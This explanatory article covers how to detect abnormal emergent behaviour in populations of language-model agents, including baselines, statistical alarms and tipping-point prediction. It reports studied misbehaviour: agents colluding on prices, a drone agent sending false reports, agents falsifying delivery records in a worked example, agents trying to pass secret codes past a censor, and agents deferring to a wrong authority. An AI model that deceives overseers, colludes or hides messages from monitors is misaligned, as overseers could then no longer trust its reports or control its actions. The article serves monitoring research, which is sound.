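# Detecting abnormal emergent behaviour in populations of language-model agents

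## Populations of language-model agents and their collective behaviour

A language-model agent is a computer program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop with tools and memory so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Agents that can affect one another form a population, even if nobody intended it. A population can develop conventions, cascading errors, price-fixing or bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, and testing any single agent may not reveal these patterns. Detecting abnormal emergent behaviour means finding them in the records of individual agents before they harm the whole system.

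### Agents, channels and logs

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model. It writes the prompt, processes the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for (such as a web search or a command on a server) and puts the result into the next prompt. It repeats this loop without a human steering each turn.

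The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness also has to manage memory. Generative Agents is a simulated town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a "memory stream", a timestamped list of everything it has perceived, done and thought. Before the agent acts, the system picks out the entries that are recent, important and relevant to the situation. From time to time, the model condenses entries into more general conclusions.

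Anything that reaches an agent's prompt can change what the agent does next, and in a population much of that material comes from other agents, most obviously through messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a company where the agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with the agents that open computer accounts and set up payroll. Shared files and memory work more slowly. For example, one agent leaves a note that another reads a week later and treats as fact.

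Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting to each other's prices in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Monitoring only messages would not have detected this interaction. Neither program was a language model, but any agents that trade can influence each other through prices in the same way.

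An agent log records one agent's messages, tool calls and timings and, where available, its reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. For an agent that buys office supplies, one minute of log might contain the request it received, a paragraph comparing two suppliers, a timed query to each price list, an order, and a message to the accounts agent. The operator keeps the log for the people monitoring the agent, and the agent should not be able to edit it, unlike its memory, which is fed back into the model and which the agent may shorten or rewrite. Messages between agents appear in both the sender's and the recipient's logs, so a full set of logs also shows which agents could have influenced which others.

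### A fad that nobody chose

In a hypothetical population of a hundred agents, fifty initially sign their messages "Best wishes" and fifty sign "Kind regards". Each agent gets about one turn per round, when it reads a message from another agent chosen at random and has a 55% chance of adopting that agent's sign-off. No agent prefers either phrase.

The share of "Kind regards" is as likely to rise as to fall at every step, so it wanders. It cannot wander forever, though. Once all hundred agents sign the same way, nobody is left from whom to copy the other phrase, and the population stays put. Mathematicians know this process as the voter model. If N is the number of agents, c the probability of copying and x the current share of one phrase, the average number of rounds until everyone agrees is roughly

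T(x) ≈ −(N/c) · [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

which comes to about 126 rounds for a hundred agents that start half and half. Which phrase wins is a coin toss.

At the agent level, meaning what each agent does when it meets another, the copying rate stays at 55% from the first round to the last. At the system level, meaning the outcome for the whole population, a fifty-fifty split has become uniformity. Emergent behaviour is a pattern like this one, which arises from interaction and cannot be found by studying agents in isolation. Hammond and colleagues define the term in much the same way and exclude mere accumulation, so a hundred agents wasting a dollar each would not count as emergent behaviour.

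A population can appear to have converged on a convention even when its agents have not influenced each other. If all hundred agents run on one model that already strongly favours "Kind regards", the population is close to uniform from the first round. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence can be hard to distinguish from retrieval, because agents that converge on a norm may have developed it together or retrieved it from their training data. They apply this warning to Project Sid, a simulation in which up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft took up trades such as farming and mining and followed collectively adopted tax rules, because human writing contains many descriptions of such behaviour.

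Experiments with the "naming game", in which agents interact in pairs and have to settle on a shared name, give better evidence of real emergence. Population-wide conventions formed, and strong collective biases appeared even when the individual agents seemed unbiased. Cutting the links between agents can stop behaviour that spreads through interaction, but it won't remove a habit that every copy of a model already has, so the distinction matters in practice.

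### Predicting, detecting and explaining

Prediction means asking, before the hundred agents are launched, whether a fad will form. Theory works well for this in the toy case. One phrase will take over after about 126 rounds, though no amount of testing will reveal which. Detection takes place while the fad is forming, using only the data so far. In round 30, "Kind regards" stands at 64%, and the person on duty has to judge whether it is taking over or just fluctuating. Explanation comes afterwards, when the outcome is known and an investigator can use complete logs to find out which agents copied which.

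People often mistake success at explaining abnormal behaviour for success at detecting it. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with high-frequency trading programs heavily involved. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kirilenko and others for the now common view that the programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Researchers were still working out the explanation seven years later, while anyone trying to detect the crash had minutes. A good explanation also doesn't prove that an early alarm was possible. An investigator who knows the outcome can usually find warning signs, but on the day those signs are mixed with a great many others that no crash follows.

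Two measures of a detector's performance are its lead time, which is the time between the first alarm and the first system-level harm, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of checks on normal behaviour that raise an alarm. For example, suppose that in a normal population each agent chooses between two sign-off phrases with equal probability every round, and that harm begins when all hundred agents use the same one, perhaps because a spam filter then blocks all their messages. A monitor checks once a round and raises an alarm when the share of agents using either phrase reaches a set threshold.

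| Alarm when one phrase reaches | False alarm rate | Average lead time | Chance that this phrase wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5.7% | 122 rounds | 60% |
| 70% | 0.008% | 111 rounds | 70% |
| 90% | practically 0 | 59 rounds | 90% |

Raising the alarm threshold from 60% to 70% shortens the warning by eleven rounds but removes almost all the false alarms, which seems worthwhile. Waiting for 90% uses up about half of the remaining time, and the main benefit is certainty about which phrase will win. Detection is much harder in real populations, mainly because nobody can specify normal behaviour for a population that has never run before.

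### Why checking agents one at a time is not enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that testing every agent thoroughly and releasing only the good ones fails because a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They showed how in a small experiment, fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5 as drivers. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described the road scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. Each driver followed the rule it was trained on, so testing it against that rule would have revealed no fault.

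The models are old and the setting is contrived. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to avoid many failures of this type, which they call miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. They are less optimistic about conflict, where the agents' goals differ, and collusion, where agents cooperate although they are supposed to compete. Both may get worse as agents become more capable.

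In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about an article from its text at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. By their definition this looks closer to accumulation than to emergence, but it poses the same problem for monitoring, since a small loss at each step is easy to dismiss. Reid and colleagues describe another way errors build up, conformity bias, in which agents that are supposed to check one another reinforce each other's mistakes and reach a false consensus.

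Incentives can also cause harm that inspecting individuals would not reveal. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. An inspector who examined the ninety captains that morning would have found nothing to worry about. Bariach and Law argue that work on individual agents is still useful, because safer agents make a safer environment more likely, but that it is not enough on its own.

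The evidence is stronger for some kinds of collective behaviour than for others. Experiments have produced conventions and compounding errors, and researchers have documented collusion between pricing algorithms in real markets. The idea that a group of agents might acquire goals of its own is far more speculative, as Hammond and colleagues said in 2025. They knew of no case among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk.

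### From simulations to open platforms

They also wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare and that developers built and tested their systems in isolation. The first claim quickly became outdated. Research simulations had already grown from the 25 agents of Park's town to more than 10,000 in AgentSociety, a model of city life, and up to a million in OASIS, a simulated social network that saves computing power by leaving many agents idle at any moment. Working teams now contain hundreds or thousands of agents. In 2026, an incident with agents at OpenAI made detection a practical problem for a leading developer.

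Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to what they call governed settings, where one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. Other populations have no single organisation in control. One example is the population on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and allows only AI agents to post. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register with a software key, and linking the account to a human operator is optional. Many of these agents are also used elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents, so whatever they pick up on the site could in principle affect that work.

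Moltbook's homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, but far fewer seem to be active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that about 185,000 agents had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. In March, Reuters reported that Meta had bought the platform (*Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*, 2026).

Agents on Moltbook show collective patterns. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity and popularity are spread as unevenly as in human communities and that attention to a post fades in a similar way, but that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion, unlike in human communities. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms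 on others.

It is harder to tell how much of this activity is interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there is social or "largely an as-if performance", and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) urges caution because the platform is new and changing quickly. The retrieval problem also fully applies here, since models trained on human forums would probably produce forum-like posts even if they did not respond to each other.

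For detection, the two settings differ mainly in access to information about the agents. A company that runs its own agents can keep every log, including reasoning traces, while an outsider watching Moltbook sees posts, comments and votes. Hammond and colleagues point out that measures of emergence may depend on information about agents that neither third parties nor rival model providers can get, so some methods that work inside a company will be useless on an open platform.

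### The order of the work

Early detection requires deciding what counts as abnormal, which is hard when a population has no history to compare with. Before launch, tests on single agents can give some idea of the conditions under which the population might tip into a different state. Once the agents are running, monitors mainly use the logs. They score them for anomalies, trace new intentions from one agent to the next, and watch for gradual drift across the population. When they find abnormal behaviour, they have to determine whether the agents are acting together or merely alike, how fast the behaviour is spreading, and whether the population recovers. All of these measurements need alarm thresholds, and the detector itself must be tested before anyone relies on it. Somebody then has to act on the alarm, and the OpenAI incident is an example of how that goes outside a simulation.

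## Deciding what counts as abnormal without a baseline

Someone monitoring a new population of agents has to choose a baseline, the behaviour they will measure deviations against, before they have observed much behaviour. They have no equivalent of the years of ordinary purchases that a bank can use to detect card fraud.

Waiting for a record to build up is of limited help. Agents keep notes and act on them later, so some change is normal. Operators also replace models and edit prompts. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively produces a different agent to test. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions to selling agents substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. Replacing a single agent may also make an old record useless.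 In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which put models from four vendors into one simulated market, a single participant could determine the price level.

A population of agents may behave differently from one run to the next even if nothing about it has changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a market of three selling agents five times with identical prompts. Only one run met their criteria for collusion. An operator sees only one run, and if it is the collusive one, the operator has no lower prices to compare the high ones with.

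Reid and colleagues suggest comparing a multi-agent system with single agents, human teams, a theoretical optimum or its own performance at launch. Human teams are a poor standard for how hundreds of agents affect one another, but each of the other comparisons gives a workable definition of "abnormal". Written rules and lists of known failures provide two more definitions, and neither requires a baseline.

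### The population's own past

In the simplest definition, behaviour is abnormal when it departs from what the same population did before. The monitor uses a stretch of past observations as a reference window and raises an alarm when current behaviour falls well outside the range seen there. For example, this comparison will show if agents suddenly send three times as many messages as last week. The method requires logs and a period that someone has reason to believe was healthy. It works for any quantity that can be computed from the logs and doesn't require a theory of what the agents ought to be doing.

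A reference window taken from the population's own behaviour can't reveal anything that was wrong from the start. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, one drone could see the whole map and told a second drone what each location was worth. The first drone gave false values in all eight runs, in 72 of its 128 reports. A reference window taken from that population would make a 56% rate of false reports look normal.

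Comparing a population with its own past behaviour also flags legitimate changes, such as a new product line or a better model. Moving the reference window forward with the population reduces these false alarms, but the monitor may then treat a gradual slide into bad behaviour as normal.

### The same agents in isolation

Another approach is to run each agent alone on the task and treat any difference between the solo runs and the population's behaviour as abnormal. This requires no record of past behaviour, and it fits the meaning of emergence most closely, because the difference should be what the interaction added.

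In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents' behaviour in isolation predicts the behaviour of groups. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate 90 moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about accepting harm for a greater good, others about making personal sacrifices to help strangers. Each model first rated every statement 12 times alone. Then groups of six agents, either six copies of one model or one copy of each model, discussed the statements in a shared chat for four rounds.

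The isolated models received the same prompt as the groups, including the claim that they were part of a group. The first agent to speak in each group had nobody to react to yet and gave much the same ratings as the isolated models, so later differences probably came from the discussion.

Differences did appear later, but the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's main claim. Erisken and colleagues conclude that isolated agents don't reliably predict groups, and report a significant difference in two thirds of same-model comparisons. Their table shows six clear cases out of twelve and one borderline case. Most of the differences are small. The effect size r, for which researchers usually count 0.1 as small and 0.5 as large, exceeded 0.1 in only two of the twelve comparisons. The statistical test also treated the 6,480 final ratings as independent, although they came from 1,080 discussions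 in which six agents had been persuading each other to agree.

Mixed groups moved further from the average of their members, with an effect size of 0.42 on accepting harm. But this difference disappeared when Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so the same number should still have expressed the same view. The isolated ratings also shifted a lot under this reversal for most models, which makes them an unreliable baseline for measuring deviations.

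*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three. In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to help others, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting rating by about 80%, but it made no significant difference when the harm was indirect. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Group behaviour may therefore be fairly predictable from tests on groups, even if tests on isolated agents would not have revealed the shift.

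The model used in the group also matters. Erisken and colleagues had another model classify the agents' stated reasons for their ratings, and it attributed 63% of Claude's relevant responses to peer pressure, against 0.2% of Gemini's. Stated reasons are not always the real ones, but a gap that large suggests that results from one model are a poor guide to a group built on another.

"In isolation" can also be hard to define. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city whose name several places share. It always asked what the user meant when it worked alone, but as the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline it never asked, in any of four scenarios with three runs each. The pipeline agent also had a job description, such as planner, which may explain as much of the change as the other agents do. Erisken and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the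 prompt constant.

Comparing a population with isolated agents misses any fault that every agent already has on its own. The comparison also fails for tasks that require other agents. For example, an agent selling alone is a monopolist, so its prices are a poor guide to how it should behave among competitors.

### A theoretical standard

In some settings, theory predicts what should happen. If several sellers offer identical goods and buyers always choose the cheapest, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The competitive price is known before the agents make any sales and doesn't depend on which models they use, so comparing actual prices with it can reveal prices that have been high and stable since launch.

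However, theory does not always predict what ordinary software does. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 possible combinations. After ten million rounds, 25 of the markets had settled near the competitive price. One algorithm, playing against itself, kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. The markets also settled at different speeds. When both sellers learned only from their own profits, the price typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a high price early on may just mean that the sellers are still learning.

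For language-model agents, the result depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected them to the market. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a set of probabilities for different prices, competition pushed prices down.

Bichler and colleagues avoid calling high prices collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also describes collusion as a narrower category, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. A price above the competitive level shows that buyers are paying too much, but showing that the sellers are cooperating requires more evidence.

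The same idea can work for teams that are supposed to cooperate. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, count a subgroup of agents as colluding if

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

where F is the team's score, x* the best possible set of choices, x the subgroup's actual choices combined with baseline choices for everyone else, and Δ the smallest loss worth worrying about. Outside a designed test, hardly anyone knows x*. Nakamura and colleagues accept this and use the result of normal operation instead, which brings back the original problem of deciding what is normal. The formula also misses what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents agree in their messages to collude and then often choose innocent actions.

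### Rules and harm thresholds

An operator can define abnormal behaviour without a baseline by writing rules for what must not happen. For example, no agent may edit its own log, and total refunds may not exceed $10,000 a day. Such rules work from the first day, and the person who receives the alarm will understand them.

A list of forbidden harms misses any harm that nobody thought to include. A threshold on harm also gives no advance warning unless the operator sets it well below the level that matters.

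Breaches can also be harmless. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a packing agent lost points while waiting for a slower picking agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking items itself in nine of ten runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and in one example it stood idle until its score had dropped to −18.8. They count the packer's picking as the failure because it violates the division of roles. But the agents' instructions set out that division only through the names of the roles, and many warehouse managers would welcome a packer who helped with the picking.

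### A list of known collective failures

Finally, a monitor can look for kinds of failure that researchers have already observed. Huang and colleagues have the broadest set of experiments for this, published in its conference version as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. The experiments cover 15 failures, each with its own small simulation and a criterion for deciding whether it occurred.

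| Failure | Setting | How often it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collusion-like pricing | Three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds | 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs under three different prompts |
| Conformity | Seven quick fact-checkers rely on popular sources that repeat a false story, three careful ones check specialist sources, and another agent decides | Wrong verdict in 6 of 10 runs |
| Deference to authority | A senior medical agent recommends the wrong treatment after another agent has recommended the right one | 0 of 10 runs normally, 10 of 10 when the prompt stressed the senior agent's experience |
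| Favouring an ally | Three agents queue for cheap computing time, and one that finishes a job can move another to the front | The first agent promoted the same partner in 4 of 6 runs |
| Secret codes | Two agents try to pass a number through a censor without agreeing on a code beforehand | 0 of 10 runs |

These numbers show that the failures can happen without anyone asking for them, but they don't estimate how common the failures are in real use. In the medical example, for instance, a remark about one agent's experience raised the error rate from zero to 100%, even though the prompt also warned that authorities can be wrong.

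The pricing result needs particular care. Goods cost the sellers 10, and a run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or if sales took place at 15 or more throughout. The prompt with the most collusion gave the agents a patient, long-term personality, which Huang and colleagues suspect contributed. But with five runs per prompt, a split as wide as 0 collusive runs against 3 would occur about one time in six even if the prompts made no difference. The sellers could also broadcast messages to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have kept prices high without communicating. And the criterion didn't test whether sellers punished anyone who undercut them, although Huang and colleagues' formal definition of collusion requires undercutting to be unprofitable.

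When a pattern on the list appears, the operator learns what kind of problem it is and perhaps how to fix it. Failures that nobody has described will go unnoticed, and existing lists are incomplete. The six failures that Reid and colleagues describe include "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, but not secret codes. Monoculture collapse is missing from the 15 failures that Huang and colleagues tested.

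### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The naming game, in which paired agents try to settle on the same name, produces conventions that are unusual but harmless. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters as the possible names. At first the pairs rarely matched, but with three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round.

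The behaviour of the 24-agent population had changed greatly from its own past, and an observer would not have predicted the letter it settled on from the behaviour of isolated agents, some of which showed no clear preference. But the agents' agreement on a letter did not harm anyone.

The opposite case is competition that destroys what the agents are competing for. Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. When the total exceeded 20, the server reduced everyone's share:

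units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

If all five agents ask for 4, each receives 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it receives 5.6 and each of the others receives 2.8. Asking for 8 is the best choice for each agent whatever the others do. But if all five ask for 8, each receives 2, half of what they would have received if they had all asked for 4.

None of the prompts Huang and colleagues tried eliminated the problem, including one that ranked staying within capacity above the agent's own task. Every request was within the permitted range. An inspector looking at any one agent would see it request the computing power its job could use, as it might if it had the server to itself. If the agents had behaved this way since launch, their behaviour would also look normal compared with their history.

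### One small market, five answers

Suppose four agents, each working for a different shop, have been selling identical reams of printer paper on an online marketplace for eight weeks. A ream costs the shops $10. The marketplace forbids agents to discuss prices, falsify delivery records or charge more than $15. Its staff notice four things:

- The price has been $14 since launch.
- Since week five, all four agents have updated their prices at exactly nine o'clock.
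- Since launch, each agent has checked a shared price feed 50 times a minute. The feed can handle 120 requests a minute and receives 200, so it drops 40% of them and customers often see outdated prices.
- In week six, one agent began marking late orders as delivered. The other three picked up the habit from shared notes.

The staff also test each agent alone. Without competitors, the agent charges $20, updates its price at irregular times, checks the feed 50 times a minute and records deliveries honestly. The staff check for known failures using Huang and colleagues' list and criteria.

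| Behaviour | Own past | Isolated agents | Theory | Rules | Known failures | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $14 price | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal | Normal | Yes |
| Nine o'clock updates | Abnormal | Abnormal | No standard | Normal | Normal | No |
| Overloaded feed | Normal | Normal | Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal | Yes |
| False delivery records | Abnormal | Abnormal | No standard | Abnormal | Abnormal | Yes |

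No definition picks out exactly the three harmful behaviours. The comparison with isolated agents correctly flags the $14 price, but only because it is lower than the $20 an agent charges without competitors, and competition is supposed to lower prices. Theory and the list do best, each finding two of the three with no false alarms. Theory does so mainly because the example's costs and capacity are known, and it does not help with the delivery records. The list catches those because it includes misreporting like that in the drone simulation, but it misses the high price by a dollar.

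### Combining a statistical test with a judgement of harm

A practical rule is to assess separately how surprising the behaviour is, which a statistical test can measure, and how much harm it would do, which requires judgement. Either can be a reason to act, and the choice of response depends on both.

For the test, the operator can simulate the population n times before launch and count the k runs that were at least as extreme as what the real population is now doing. The p-value, meaning the probability of a result at least this extreme if the real population is just another such run, is

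p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With five simulated runs for comparison, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, so even a bizarre result is weak evidence. A 1% threshold requires at least 99 runs. Some of them should use slightly reworded prompts, a variation that Reid and colleagues recommend testing, so that the baseline includes harmless differences. If a population is too expensive to simulate, the operator can only compare it with its own past behaviour or with isolated agents, and both comparisons can miss some abnormal behaviour.

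To judge how harmful a behaviour is, it helps to ask who would be worse off, and by how much, if every agent did it for a month. Imagining it at full scale matters because harmful emergent behaviour often starts with one or two agents.

In the paper market, the false delivery records are surprising and harmful, so the staff should cut off the shared notes at once and investigate afterwards. The nine o'clock updates are surprising but harmless. Someone should find out why they happen, record the explanation and leave the agents alone. The exception is if the marketplace plans to host thousands of agents, because simultaneous updates could then overload the feed. If nobody can tell whether a surprising behaviour is harmful, the staff can stop it from spreading to more agents and set a deadline for a decision.

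The $14 price and the overloaded feed would probably pass the statistical test, because simulations of the same agents would show the same behaviour. They are faults in how the market works, and the remedy is to redesign it, for example by limiting each agent to 30 feed requests a minute or by hiding rivals' price histories. Because no statistical alarm will flag these faults, staff need to ask the question about harm regularly, even in weeks when nothing unusual has happened.

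## Predicting tipping points from tests on single agents

Simulating a whole population a hundred times before launch takes a lot of compute. It takes less to measure how one agent reacts to what other agents do, and then calculate how a population of such agents would behave. The aim is to find the tipping point, the value of some condition at which a small change moves the population to a different state. For example, an unwanted behaviour might stay rare if 5% of agents start with it but spread to most of them if 6% do.

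Social scientists can rarely predict a group's tipping point from tests on individuals, because people may behave differently in a laboratory and won't answer the same question 200 times. A language model with no memory of earlier questions gives each answer with the same probability whenever it receives the same prompt, whether in a test or in a population.

### Measuring one agent's response

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used this method to predict how far a post spreads on a simulated social network where every user is an agent. The agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. Each agent received a prompt describing it as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, along with a post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post. The agent then answered YES or NO to whether it would share the post.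 The four posts said that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

The quantity they measured is

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it

For each post and each pair of m and k, they sent the prompt 200 times and took the fraction of YES answers, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035. Each possible number of sharers among an agent's contacts needs its own batch of 200, so an agent with 100 contacts needs 100 batches. The total number of queries therefore grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.

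To test their predictions, Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations with 1,000 agents. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Any agent with a contact who has shared the post then decides whether to share it, and decides again whenever more of its contacts do. Agents can't undo a share, and the cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. The simulations used random networks with an average of two or five contacts per agent, and a third kind of network with an average of about six, in which a few hubs have far more contacts than the other agents. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting fractions of seeds, or nine in one case.

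### From one agent to a thousand

An agent that says no may get another chance, so the calculation needs the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For instance, if an agent shares with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The next step is a mean-field calculation, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours with average ones. Let q be the probability that a random link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

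q = s + (1 − s) · Σ r(k) · A(k, q)

where s is the starting fraction of seeds, r(k) the share of links that lead to an agent with k contacts, and A(k, q) the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. Starting from q = 0, a computer applies the formula repeatedly until q stops changing, and the final q gives the size of the cascade. In many networks, a slightly larger s can make the result jump from a small cascade to one that covers most of the population. The same measurements work for any network whose numbers of contacts they cover, without further queries to the model.

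Baumann and Starnini define the tipping point as the starting fraction at which the cascade reaches half of the agents. Their calculation gives these values:

| Post | Average of 2 contacts | Average of 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | None up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
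| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations mostly agreed closely with the calculation. The post about the police and, to a lesser extent, the one about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted. This is puzzling because the simulated agents received the same prompts as in the measurement. An error in this direction is dangerous because an alarm based on the prediction would come late.

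### Why 2 in 10 differs from 20 in 100

The main finding is that the measurement has to include the number of contacts who shared a post, as well as the fraction. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Measuring the response only against the fraction would treat these two cases as the same, because 20% of contacts had shared the post in both.

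That mistake can ruin the prediction. Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all the numbers of contacts in a network. On the network with hubs, the averaged response predicted that 1% of agents or fewer could start a cascade across the population, while the full response put the tipping point between 4% and 13%. The average gave every number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had it, so agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but 94% of the average. These agents share at lower fractions than other agents do. Weighting the average by how common each number of contacts is reduced the typical error but didn't remove it.

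Testing an agent in one large group, where it sees everyone else, predicts tipping points no better. An operator who assumes that the agent responds to the fraction of its contacts who share the post will predict that every network tips at the smallest starting fraction tried. An operator who assumes that it responds to the number who share will predict that the post hardly spreads beyond the seeds, because an agent with four contacts can never see 20 contacts share it.

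### Working through a sparse network

The post about guns shows the opposite error, a cascade that the averaged response misses. In a network where most agents have few contacts, a post can grow from a very small start only if one sharing contact is often enough to persuade an agent. The network scientist Duncan Watts turned this into a condition, which Baumann and Starnini evaluate for each post:

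R = Σ r(k) · (k − 1) · f(1, k)

An agent that receives the post through one contact has k − 1 other contacts to pass it to, so R is the average number of further sharers that each new sharer produces while sharers are still rare. R is a form of the reproduction number, which a monitor can also estimate from logs once the population is running. If R is above 1, the post spreads even when very few agents share it at first.

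In a random network with two contacts per agent on average, 27% of links lead to an agent with two contacts and another 27% to an agent with three. For the gun post, f(1, 2) = 1.00 and f(1, 3) = 0.82, which gives:

- agents with two contacts: 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27
- agents with three contacts: 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44
- all other agents: about 0.08

The total is 0.79, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Since 0.79 is below 1, a cascade from a single seed should die out after a few steps. But it is close enough to 1 that a modest number of seeds can spread the post widely, presumably because their cascades overlap and some agents then see two contacts share. The calculation puts the tipping point at 16 seeds among 1,000 agents (1.6%), from which the post reaches about 730 agents. In the full simulations, where the lowest starting fraction was 2%, the post reached half of the agents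 when about 3% were seeds. Some disagreement is normal because chance blurs a sharp jump in a population of only 1,000.

The averaged response gives an agent with one sharing contact out of three a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.82. An operator relying on it would have expected no jump on this network.

### How much the match proves

The close match between calculation and simulation is unsurprising, because each simulated agent had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The measurement varied both numbers, so f(m, k) describes the agent's behaviour completely. Baumann and Starnini say they expected the match. Their experiment is better evidence about what a measurement must include than about how predictable deployed agents are.

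The study covers one small model, one prompt, four posts and a yes-or-no choice. It does not test whether rewording a post changes the response. Deployed agents also remember earlier events, read each other's arguments and may know who is making them, and each of these adds something to measure. If an operator tried every combination, the number of queries would soon become unmanageable.

### Adding memory and changing the group size

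Some agents have so few possible memories that researchers can measure their response to each one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the naming game with two possible words and agents that remember their last five meetings. Such an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For each of four models and eleven pairs of words, they used the model's output scores to find the probability of each word given every possible memory. They could then simulate large populations without calling the model again, and they checked the method against simulations with live models.

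Interaction produced preferences in neutral agents, as in earlier naming games, and sometimes strengthened or reversed preferences that agents already had. The outcome also depended heavily on the number of agents. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", they chose "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. Runs with ten agents would therefore suggest that either word could win. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

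A small trial can even give the opposite result to a larger one. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

The outcome of the sign-off fad in the first section was random because the agents copied both phrases equally readily. Here, slight differences in how an agent reacts to its memories determine which option wins, so testing a single agent can predict the winner. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for any gap between what agents prefer alone and what the group settles on, whether or not it is harmful.

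### How many determined agents it takes

A population that has settled on one behaviour can still change if some of its agents always do something else, because an attacker controls them or they are following a faulty instruction. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that can make the rest switch. In experiments with people, it has been about 25%.

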